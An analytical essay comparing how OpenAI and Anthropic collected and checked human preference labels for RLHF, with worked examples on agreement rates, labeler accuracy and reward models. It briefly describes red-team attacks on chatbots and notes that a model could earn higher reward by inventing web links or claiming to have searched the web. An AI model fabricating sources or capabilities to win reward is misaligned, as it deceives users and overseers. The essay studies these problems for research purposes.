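Bai and colleagues explain in an appendix why they didn't follow OpenAI's 2020 practice of checking workers against gold labels and one another. Their first objection is that open-ended conversations vary in too many ways at once. Their quality depends on the topic, the worker's writing and the model's ability, and choosing the better reply gets harder as conversations become more sophisticated. If a worker asks for the capital of Peru and one reply is wrong, nearly everyone will choose the other. If she asks whether to tell her employer about a medical diagnosis, both replies may be sensible, and careful people may disagree about which is more helpful. Workers who often raised difficult topics therefore tended to get lower agreement scores.

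The second objection is that Anthropic kept changing the models that wrote the replies. A worker whose agreement rate fell from one month to the next might have become careless, or the replies might have improved and become harder to choose between. The preference models had the same difficulty. The final one predicted workers' choices correctly 74% of the time on base data but only 67% on online data.

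Anthropic tried a form of peer review in which workers read each other's conversations, gave their own ratings for each pair of replies, and rated the conversation as a whole. Agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to the quality of the conversation. The researchers then considered judging workers by how well they reviewed instead of by the conversations they wrote, but these results agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks.

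An invented example shows how a better worker can get a lower score. Dana likes to ask about difficult decisions, such as whether her father should move into a care home. Luis mostly asks for recipes and simple facts. Suppose that every comparison has a better reply, that each is either easy or hard, and that Dana is the better judge of both kinds:

| | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
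| Dana picks the better reply | 95% | 75% |
| Luis picks the better reply | 90% | 65% |
| The reviewer picks the better reply | 90% | 60% |

If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer agrees with Dana whenever both are right or both are wrong. On easy comparisons this happens 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time, and on hard ones 55% of the time. For Luis the rates are 82% and 53%. Dana scores higher on each kind, but 80 of her 100 comparisons are hard and only 20 of his are:

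- Dana: 20 × 0.86 + 80 × 0.55 = 61 agreements out of 100
- Luis: 80 × 0.82 + 20 × 0.53 = 76 agreements out of 100

A company that kept the worker with the higher score would keep Luis. It would also encourage Dana to ask easier questions, although a dataset of easy questions would teach the model less. Better reviewers would not solve the problem, because Dana would score 79% and Luis 85% even if the reviewer were always right.

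The example suggests that giving both workers the same saved conversations would partly solve the problem. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard comparisons, the original reviewer would agree with Dana about 71% of the time and with Luis about 68% of the time. This ranks them correctly, but the gap is so small that Anthropic would need more than a thousand comparisons to be reasonably confident in the ranking. A more accurate reviewer would help a great deal. One who was always right would agree with Dana 85% of the time and with Luis 78% of the time.

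The appendix's argument is therefore strong against scoring workers on conversations they wrote themselves, but weaker against testing them on a fixed set. Anthropic was able to build such a set, since the 63% agreement rate between its workers and its researchers comes from about 320 saved comparisons. However, a worker who judges her own conversations well might do worse on a fixed test of other people's, because only the author of a conversation knows exactly what she wanted from it. The saved replies would also have become outdated as the models improved, much as Scale's test questions did in OpenAI's 2019 project.

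The failure of peer review also raises doubts about Anthropic's own method. When Anthropic chose its workers, it relied on the conjecture that good writers are usually good judges. If so, workers who reviewed well should mostly have been the ones whose conversations impressed the researchers, but the two measures agreed poorly. This result does not support the conjecture, though the review scores may have been too noisy to show a real relationship. Bai and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the scores.

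Bai and colleagues expected to find ways around these problems, and pointed out that they had achieved their results without better quality control.

### Where Anthropic set the standard

Anthropic gave its workers more guidance than its stated approach might suggest. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. Workers saw basic instructions when they opened the interface, and those collecting helpfulness data could follow a link to a longer version.

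In its longer instructions, Anthropic compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert. It warned workers about made-up facts, irrelevant chatter and claims by the assistant that it could do things like look something up or ask a colleague. It also asked workers to choose a button near the middle if two replies were equally good or bad. Since Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, many of these choices were probably not used to train the preference model.

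Anthropic also graded example replies. One of its examples was the question about introducing a dog to a cat, with five possible answers:

- A request to describe the pets in more detail is friendly but indirect, because the assistant can start helping without this information.
- A link to a website with "great advice" deserves suspicion, because the assistant has no internet access and often invents links.
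- A statistic about pet owners, followed by advice to feed the animals right next to each other, is overconfident. The number is made up and the advice is wrong.
- A story about the assistant's son Cody, who is good with animals, is misleading because an AI has no son.
- Advice to introduce the animals slowly, give each a safe place to retreat to and get professional help with serious problems is "great".

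In one example, a worker asks how much a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called an exact price of $317 a terrible response, because the model had no way to get that information. Anthropic considered it good for the model to reply that it couldn't search the internet, and better to also give a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars.

These examples resemble the feedback OpenAI gave its recruits in 2020 and are just as prescriptive. By their standard, someone who prefers the reply about Cody because it sounds warm is making a mistake. Unlike OpenAI's recruits, Anthropic's workers did not have to pass a test on such examples.

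Researchers communicated with the select workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases as they came up. Partway through the project, they sent the group a list of more advanced things to try. One was to ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit to being an AI. Another was to ask nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, so that the model would learn to contradict the user.

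The same message suggested that workers ask for important information and treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. This comes close to a definition of "harmful", and not everyone would share it. Without this suggestion, a worker might have considered a wrong answer about medication unhelpful and reserved "harmful" for insults and dangerous instructions.

During the online phase, Upwork workers could also rewrite one of the model's replies. When they did, Anthropic recorded the edited reply as preferred to the original, instead of recording the worker's choice between the model's two replies. This affected less than 10% of the online data.

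It is hard to say how much this guidance shaped the final labels. Bai and colleagues say that their worker pool changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, so early comparisons may reflect less guidance than later ones. They did not test whether workers understood the instructions, and many workers seem to have departed from them in at least one respect.

### The dead links

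Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies containing broken web links that the model had made up. They describe these links as probably one of the simplest lies to expose, since a worker only had to click. The longer instructions warned workers about made-up links and asked them to check specific claims, but the researchers also say they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking.

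The paper doesn't explain why workers chose these replies. A link may have made an answer look well researched, and people paid per task had a financial reason not to click it. Some workers may also never have opened the longer instructions.

Whatever the cause, this is a systematic error, as the preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 project probably was. Because many of the crowdworkers make the same mistake, collecting more labels would not correct it, and the language model could earn a higher score by inventing links.

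Anthropic's spot-checks were poorly suited to catching workers who rewarded invented links, because a worker could write thoughtful, varied messages and still reward such a link every time one appeared. Gold labels on a few dozen replies with dead links would have exposed the habit quickly, if the researchers had checked the links themselves.

Other errors are harder to catch. In one test, a model answered a question about the origin of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops penalizing errors once they are subtle enough, and consider this a reason not to rely on it to make models honest.

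### The red team

The workers who attacked the models had the most freedom. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) relied on the workers' choices between replies instead of defining "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective. They gave workers a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject per attack.

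The red team had 324 members in the United States, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, and a minority of workers also produced most of the helpfulness data. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on a single model with 52 billion parameters, because Anthropic used the choices from those conversations to train its harmlessness preference model.

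MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some produced them quickly by reusing templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only the group and the letter. Anthropic's preference for checking writing makes sense here, since anyone who reads ten such conversations in a row will notice the pattern. A test of agreement might miss it, because a worker who reuses templates can still accurately choose the more insulting of two insults.

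Judging some attacks required expertise, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had it. If a model gives two different recipes for methamphetamine, for example, only a person who knows some chemistry can tell which is more dangerous. The researchers suggested asking specialist organizations to test the models, or letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert to judge them.

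The open instructions also left gaps in the data. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, even though the models had learned from some code. They found in their own informal testing that asking a model to play a malicious character could produce offensive replies, but the released data had no attacks of this kind. They could have suggested more kinds of attack, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity and were unsure how much guidance to give.

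After collecting the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues tested how far people agreed about which ones had succeeded. Each attacker had rated the conversation from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Three Upwork workers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale, half of them with the 52-billion-parameter model above and half with a model trained by RLHF. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a form of chance-corrected agreement for more than two judges:

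| Judges | Rating | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

The first figure is low partly because Fleiss's kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as just as much of a disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4. Agreement rose when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and rose a little further when they left out the attackers' ratings. The attackers may have judged the results differently from later readers because they knew what they had been trying to achieve.

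Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as "poor to fair". Even a small group of reviewers in regular contact with Anthropic's researchers disagreed considerably about what counted as bad behavior when left to decide for themselves. The reviewers judged whole conversations, so their agreement does not measure the reliability of the choices between two replies that trained the preference model.

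## The agreement rates the two labs reported

OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers on 73–77% of summary comparisons in 2020. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers on about 63% of comparisons between chatbot replies in 2022. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had better labelers, because the labs compared different kinds of text and counted the answers differently.

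### The published rates

| Project | Who chose | Which comparisons | Agreement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Labeler and researcher | Summaries from one model, before RLHF | 77% | 73–81% |
| | Two researchers | Same | 73% | 65–81% |
| | Labeler and researcher | Reward model's training data | 73% | 67–79% |
| | Two labelers | Reward model's training data | 72% | Not given |
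| | Labeler and researcher | Final evaluations | 73% | 67–79% |
| | Two labelers | Final evaluations | 73% | 69–77% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened labelers | Not specified | 72.6% | 71–74% |
| | Two held-out labelers | Not specified | 77.3% | 76–79% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworker and researcher | About 320 from the test set | About 63% | 58–68% (estimated) |

The two OpenAI papers use different margins of error. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, so their 77 ± 2% corresponds to a 95% interval of about 77 ± 4%. Ouyang and colleagues report 95% intervals of 72.6 ± 1.5% and 77.3 ± 1.3%. The table gives all margins as 95% intervals.

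Bai and colleagues give no margin of error for their 63% agreement rate. If each of their 320 examples is one independent comparison, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 320), or about 2.7 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger if several examples came from the same conversation.

The best-known agreement rate, 77%, comes from a narrow set of comparisons between summaries by a single model. Stiennon and colleagues used this set because their researchers had labeled more of it than of anything else. They estimate 73% agreement for the data that trained the reward model, weighting each labeler by the amount of work they did. The 73% figure is the better measure of the quality of the TL;DR comparisons.

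The 77% is four points higher than the rate at which the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be luck. Elsewhere in the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues describe labelers' agreement with researchers as "nearly as high as" the researchers' agreement with each other.

Bai and colleagues call their 63% agreement rate "poor", though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative. Their preference model predicted workers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these examples than on the full test set, so the examples may have been unusually hard or badly labeled.

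Bai and colleagues used the same examples to compare workers, researchers and the preference model. The model and the workers agreed most often, as expected, since the model was trained on workers' choices. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. The paper does not report how often two researchers agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 63% agreement with the researchers means the workers judged poorly.

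### Why 77% and 63% are hard to compare

Agreement depended heavily on how difficult the comparisons were. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest summary comparisons, which were between two summaries that the same RLHF-trained model had written with a lot of randomness. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one. This 15-point spread is slightly larger than the gap between 77% and 63%, even though researchers judged both the hardest and the easiest comparisons.

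Labelers' agreement with researchers varied even more, from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest labelers on the easiest. Part of that spread therefore reflects differences among labelers.

*ReFigBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with an automated judge that scored attempts to recreate scientific figures as slides. The judge agreed with people about half the time when its scores for two attempts were less than two points apart, and 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

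Anthropic's comparisons were probably closer to OpenAI's hard cases, because both replies often came from the same model. The gap nearly disappears when Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is compared with OpenAI's 65% instead of its 77%. The two comparisons are equally selective, and neither shows which company's labelers were better.

The tasks also differed. Anthropic drew its sample from 140,000 comparisons, 44,000 of which came from red-teaming, where workers chose the more harmful reply. If Anthropic sampled at random, about 100 of the 320 examples came from red-teaming. OpenAI's labelers and researchers both read posts by strangers, while Anthropic's workers judged replies in their own conversations, and a researcher might not know the purpose of those conversations.

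Ties complicate the comparison further. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that one can calculate agreement with or without them. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs. They both pick a winner on 60 pairs and choose the same one on 51. On another 30 pairs, one of them calls a tie and the other doesn't. On the last 10, both call a tie. Their agreement could then be:

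- 85%, if one leaves out every pair with a tie (51 out of 60);
- 76%, if one gives half a point when only one person calls a tie (76 out of 100);
- 61%, if one counts only exact matches (61 out of 100).

Stiennon and colleagues used the first method. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used the half-point rule for 119 comparisons of model outputs and reported 72% agreement. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and outside annotators judged 209 pairs of answers. Their agreement rose to 77% when the researchers left out pairs rated as ties, and the two groups made opposite choices on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% were presumably pairs that one group called a tie. Leaving those out too, as OpenAI would have done, gives 92% agreement.

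Anthropic's practice of discarding workers' weakest preferences probably raised its agreement rate. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT labelers to mark ties, but Ouyang and colleagues do not explain how they counted ties when measuring agreement.

The InstructGPT figures also measure agreement among labelers. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often the labelers they hired agreed with researchers on the actual work. Bai and colleagues nevertheless describe their 63% as poor compared with both OpenAI papers. *TaP* (2025) combines the Anthropic and InstructGPT results into a "commonly reported" range of 60–75%, as if they measured the same thing, and presents its own rate of nearly 80% among human annotators as better.

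In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. They first call this rate "quite high", but later write that the labelers disagree "on many examples". Both descriptions are fair, because 73% corrected for chance is 0.46 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why unscreened labelers agreed more

The held-out labelers for InstructGPT came from the same companies as the main team, but they took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it, and the explanations below are conjecture.

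The two groups may have judged different comparisons. Held-out labelers only evaluated models, while the screened team also ranked outputs for training, most of which came from similar models. Evaluations often compared a strong model with a weak one, which makes agreement easier. In one evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Two people who each preferred InstructGPT at that rate would agree about 75% of the time even if their choices were independent.

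OpenAI also gave labelers different priorities for the training data and the final evaluations. If the 72.6% agreement rate includes pairs of labels made under different instructions, some of the disagreement came from OpenAI's instructions rather than the labelers.

Alternatively, the screening may have lowered agreement by working as intended, since people who are sensitive to the preferences of different groups might disagree more about difficult material. This can explain only a small part of the gap, because labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. To account for all 4.7 points, agreement on those prompts would have to be 68 points lower among screened labelers than among held-out ones.

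Finally, the held-out labelers may have relied more on the same simple cues. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favor assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. If everyone chooses the more confident answer, agreement will be high even when that answer is wrong.

A difference in the comparisons seems the most likely explanation, given how much their difficulty affected agreement in 2020. If so, the two rates are weak evidence of what the screening test achieved.

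### What the rates imply about accuracy

One can estimate how accurate judges are from how often they agree, if every comparison has one right answer and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose one judge is right with probability a and another with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Rearranging this gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

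The left side is the chance-corrected agreement for a choice between two options. It equals the product of the two accuracies on the right, each corrected for chance in the same way.

For OpenAI's summaries in 2020, the calculation has two steps:

1. Two researchers agreed 73% of the time, so (2a − 1)² = 0.46. This gives 2a − 1 = 0.68, and each researcher was right about 84% of the time.
2. Labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, so 0.68 × (2b − 1) = 0.54. This gives 2b − 1 = 0.80, and labelers were right about 90% of the time.

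Labelers could have been more accurate than the researchers, since they spent many more hours on the task. But that result depends on the gap between 73% and 77%, which is uncertain. If the true rate between researchers were 77%, one standard error above 73%, both groups would be correct about 87% of the time. In the final evaluations, where labelers agreed with researchers and with each other 73% of the time, the model gives both groups an accuracy of 84%.

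For Anthropic, one has to assume a value for the researchers' accuracy. The results vary considerably:

| If Anthropic's researchers were right | Two researchers would agree | Crowdworkers were right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 63% of the time | 76% of the time |
| 84% of the time | 73% of the time | 69% of the time |
| 95% of the time | 91% of the time | 64% of the time |

The 84% in the middle row comes from OpenAI's researchers, who were judging a different kind of text. If Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other only 63% of the time, the workers were about as accurate as the researchers, and the low agreement mostly reflects how hard the comparisons were. If the researchers agreed with each other 91% of the time, the workers were much less accurate. Anthropic could have settled this by having two researchers label the same few hundred examples.

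One can test the model against a result from Stiennon and colleagues. On training comparisons that several people labeled, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time.

The model predicts almost the same improvement. Labelers in the training data agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was correct about 83% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be correct about 92% of the time and would agree with the researchers on 78% of comparisons.

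Other models can produce 72% agreement but fit the voting result badly. If everyone agreed on 44% of the comparisons and tossed a coin on the rest, two people would agree 72% of the time (44 + 28). Taking a vote wouldn't help, though, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss.

### Where the accuracy model fails

The model fails when judges' mistakes are related, as they probably were at Anthropic. The preference model agreed with workers more often than with researchers. If all three made unrelated mistakes, this would mean the workers were more accurate than the researchers. More plausibly, the preference model had learned the workers' habits, such as preferring replies with invented links.

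It also agreed with researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This fits the idea that learning from many labels cancels some of the workers' random errors while keeping the ones they share. Similarly, *ReFigBench* reports that its automated judge agreed with individual annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

Discussion also makes judgments less independent. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over. Applying the formula anyway would give an estimated accuracy of 97% for each researcher. They may have improved their judgments by pointing out details that others had missed, or some may have given in. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that labelers who exchange information may anchor on each other's views or try to avoid conflict. The same concern applies to OpenAI's labelers, who discussed difficult cases in a shared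 chat room.

When people want different things, there may be no right answer. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot how to get her sister to repay a loan, and get one gentle reply and one blunt one. If everyone reads both carefully and 84% prefer the gentle one, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), the same rate as OpenAI's researchers. Under the formula, each person would be 84% accurate, even though nobody made a mistake.

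The voting test cannot detect this problem. A majority of three labelers would prefer the gentle reply 93% of the time, so voting would seem to improve accuracy when it only made the minority's view rarer. If the same labelers preferred blunt answers every time, they would also seem to be the least accurate on the team, and a company that dismissed its lowest performers would lose their view entirely.

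This is a bigger concern for Anthropic's conversations than for OpenAI's summaries, because people can at least check a summary against the post. Later datasets of open-ended requests also show low agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. It reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 respectively, and treats many of the disagreements as real differences in preference. These kappas give partial credit for near-matches in how strongly people preferred an answer, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.26.

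If the right answer is defined as whatever the researchers prefer, the labelers' accuracy on the 2020 summary comparisons would be 77%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* interprets OpenAI's labelers in roughly this way, as an extension of the designers' judgment. But the researchers disagreed with each other on about 27% of those comparisons, so OpenAI would still have had to decide which researcher's judgment counted.

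### What changed between 2019 and 2020

Correcting for chance makes the 2020 summary rates comparable with those from 2019, when judges chose among four outputs. Researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Labelers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to between 0.46 and 0.54, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.28 to about 0.45.

The labelers' judgments therefore changed much more than the researchers'. The 2020 project used different summaries and left out ties, but these changes should have affected both groups. Labelers' agreement with researchers rose whichever of the conflicting 2019 figures is correct. If we use the number in the main text of Ziegler and colleagues instead of the one in their appendix, agreement starts at 0.28, still far below the 2020 level.

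These rates cannot show which of OpenAI's changes to its instructions, training, selection and feedback was responsible.

The accuracy model also suggests that labelers in 2019 shared some mistakes. The product rule also works for four options if mistakes are spread evenly among the three wrong ones. On Reddit summaries, the researchers' corrected accuracy was √0.48, or 0.69, and the labelers' was 0.17 / 0.69, or 0.25. Two labelers with unrelated mistakes should have agreed only about 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. Even if the true agreement between labelers and researchers was 48%, ten points higher than measured, the model would predict only 40% agreement between two labelers.

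On the other task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, the model predicts 35% agreement and the labelers agreed 38% of the time. So the excess agreement appears mainly on summaries, where Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying instead of judging quality. This calculation depends on the appendix's figures. If the main text's figures are right, the model fits the summaries well and the excess appears on the stories instead. Scale had also kept freelancers who matched its trusted workers, which could have given the labelers a common standard even if they weren't just checking for copying.

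The excess had disappeared by 2020. From how often the labelers agreed with researchers and with each other on the training data, the model predicts that two researchers would agree 74% of the time. The rate measured on the narrower set was 73%. OpenAI's training may have removed the labelers' shared mistakes, or it may have taught them to make the same mistakes as the researchers, which would produce equally good agreement.

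## What experiments say about screening and filtering

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports trying both methods on the same task. A clean test would have two teams label the same prompts and outputs, one team screened for agreement with researchers and the other chosen for its writing. Researchers would then train a reward model on each team's labels and have outsiders judge the results. Each published experiment covers only part of this test.

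### Removing weaker labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the TL;DR comparisons by discarding some of them, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. One filter removed choices below a confidence threshold the researchers set for each labeler. Those choices were less useful than the others, but the reward model still did better when they were included. Excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

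Hesitant labels can be useful because they are right more often than wrong. If a labeler picks the better summary on 60% of the pairs she finds difficult, her choices contain some information. Removing hesitant labels also shrinks the dataset, and in the same project each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

OpenAI's training course and dismissals had probably already removed most of the worst labelers. Even the weakest of those who remained agreed with the researchers on hard comparisons about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so dropping labelers like these removes usable labels. We can't tell from these results what would have happened if OpenAI had kept recruits who clicked at random, so they don't show that its selection of labelers was useless.

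Filtering also leaves a company with fewer labels, whereas a company that rejects a candidate can hire someone else. Suppose a team works 100 hours, 20 of them by its weakest members. The filtering test compares labels from all 100 hours with labels from the other 80. With screening, the company could have had 100 hours from better labelers.

The researchers appear to have measured the reward models' accuracy on labels from the same team that labeled the training data. If most of the team had shared a bad habit, a filter that removed the habit from that data would have seemed to make the model worse.

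Researchers can give weak labels less influence instead of dropping them. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotator agreement as a sign of how strong a preference was, which produced better reward models than treating all labels alike.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that discarding data improved results on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. A small language model relabeled the comparisons, and a larger model trained on either the new labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model then scored the larger model. In one experiment, the score was 61.8% with the human labels, 63.2% with all of the small model's labels, and 71.3% with only the 30% it was most confident about. With a different pair of models, the scores were 64.4%, 65.9% and 67.7%.

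This does not necessarily contradict the 2020 result. A person's confidence reflects only their own view of a pair, while a model trained on many people's choices can identify pairs on which most of them would agree. The final judge was also a reward model, so if it shared the small model's bias, the evaluation would have counted that bias as success.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) considers another filter, annotators' self-consistency. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These are large changes, but the paper leaves open whether they would lead to better reward models.

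A consistency test might have suited Anthropic, because it can remove careless workers without removing those who disagree with the researchers. But it would miss any mistake that a worker makes every time. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

### Labelers outside the training group

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the people who trained it. They asked the held-out labelers, who had taken no screening test, to compare several models' outputs with those of a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example responses. They ranked the models much as the screened team did, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3.

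This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the original GPT-3 was much worse than InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3's answers included made-up information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. People can notice many of these failures without special sensitivity or training. A comparison between two similar models would have been more likely to reveal differences between the groups.

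The held-out labelers also only judged the finished models. Their ratings show that people outside the team liked the models the screened labelers had helped train, but not whether unscreened labelers could have helped train equally good ones. The two groups' similar rankings do suggest that training on the held-out labelers' judgments would have changed the model in roughly the same way.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn, training three versions of the model each time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of labelers in the left-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time.

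The drop of 2.8 points is small but too large to be chance. Pairs of screened labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it had learned from about as well as a colleague would, and the choices of other labelers slightly less well.

All five groups had passed the screening test and received the same training, so the drop shows how much people still differed afterward and is little evidence of what the screening achieved. It would have been useful to test the reward models on the held-out labelers as a sixth group. An accuracy of 69% in predicting their choices would have meant that the screening probably made little difference to people's preferences, while 60% would have suggested that the screened team had learned its own standard.

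### How a model can do better than its labelers

Anthropic's preference model did surprisingly well given that its training labels matched Anthropic researchers' judgments only 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested it on the HHH evaluation, a set of comparisons that Askell and colleagues had created to measure whether models favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model chose the intended reply 86% of the time. People averaged 75% on the same evaluation, according to the developers of PaLM, a Google language model.

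This is good evidence that the crowdworkers' labels taught the model much of what Anthropic wanted. However, the comparisons were designed to have a right answer, so they were probably clearer than the ones workers usually faced. The labels also may not explain the whole result, because Anthropic had first trained its preference models on preference data from other sources.

A reward model can outperform its labelers because it learns from all of them at once. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models careless annotators as choosing at random. Random choices, like misclicks, make the preferred kind of reply win less often, but it still wins more than half the time, so a reward model that learns which kind usually wins can score it higher every time.

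The same process makes shared errors worse. In an invented example, workers judge 100 pairs, and in 10 of them the worse reply contains a made-up link. Workers choose the better reply 75% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 30% of the time when the other reply has a link. Suppose the reward model learns perfectly which reply most workers would choose:

| | 90 ordinary pairs | 10 pairs with a made-up link | Total correct |
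|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 67.5 | 3 | 70.5 |
| Reward model | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The reward model is far more accurate than the workers overall, yet it is wrong on every comparison that involves a link. Three in ten workers chose the reply without the link, but the model follows the majority and always picks the reply with it.

Real reward models are much less tidy, but OpenAI's summarization data show signs of both effects. On one set of summaries, the larger of two reward models agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, about the same as a single labeler at 77.7%. The majority view of at least three labelers agreed with the researchers 84.4% of the time, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the majority and the reward model could be due to chance.

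The reward model also favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. On another set, labelers chose the longer summary 57% of the time and the reward model 60%. Stiennon and colleagues then had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time. When an edit lengthened a summary, the model and the people preferred the improved version almost equally often.

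On the HHH evaluation, Anthropic's preference model was confidently wrong about three comparisons. In each, the better reply admitted that the assistant didn't know the answer, while the worse reply sounded thorough but was misleading.

The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply apologized for not knowing and suggested using Google. The preference model strongly favored the other reply, which claimed to have searched the web and gave a detailed explanation containing several errors. It said there are 270 electors in total, but there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

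Bai and colleagues suggest that the model was unprepared for such examples because people had written them, while it had learned only from replies written by models. Another possible explanation is that the workers, who often rewarded made-up links and did little fact-checking, may have taught the model that a detailed answer is better than an honest "I don't know." The first explanation implies that Anthropic needed more varied replies, and the second that it needed workers who checked facts, or instructions that made them do so.

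Anthropic's other tests could not settle this. The preference model's scores closely matched workers' choices, but if workers choose replies with made-up links 70% of the time, a model that matches their choices will predict the same rate.

The researchers also split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on the first preference model and tracked its scores on the second. Both scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first preference model gave higher scores than the second. Comparing the scores is a good way to find quirks that one preference model picked up by chance. But a bad habit shared by most workers would appear in both halves of the data, so both preference models would reward it.

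### Trained and untrained people judging the same items

A better way to find shared errors is to have a different kind of judge evaluate the same outputs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* did this with 209 pairs of answers from a model made by Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. The questions covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other subjects. One group of judges were highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other came from the general public. For each pair, judges could pick either answer or call it a tie.

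The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie. Training therefore seems to have affected whether people noticed a difference more than which answer they preferred. This is somewhat reassuring for Anthropic, which discarded its workers' weakest preferences. But the test is small, and a few reversals can matter if they all involve the same kind of mistake.

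The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, mostly ones the two groups had disagreed on. Its judgments matched the trained staff's 64% of the time and the public's 44%. This suggests that the trained staff were often right, but GPT-4's judgments might reflect the same standards as theirs.

Trained and untrained people can disagree much more about matters of taste. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 people from graduate creative writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared short human and AI passages imitating well-known authors, without knowing which were which. Some of the AI models had only been given instructions, and others had been trained on the imitated author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage for its writing quality, with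 chance-corrected agreement (κ) in parentheses. The first row is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| AI passages | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions alone | 27% (0.41) | 57% (0.08) |
| After training on the author's works | 58% (0.67) | 70% (0.12) |

With instructions alone, the groups had opposite preferences. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would score the AI passage about 0.3 higher than the human one, while a model trained on the writers' choices would score it about 1.0 lower. Collecting more labels from general readers would only reduce the uncertainty in the first model's scores.

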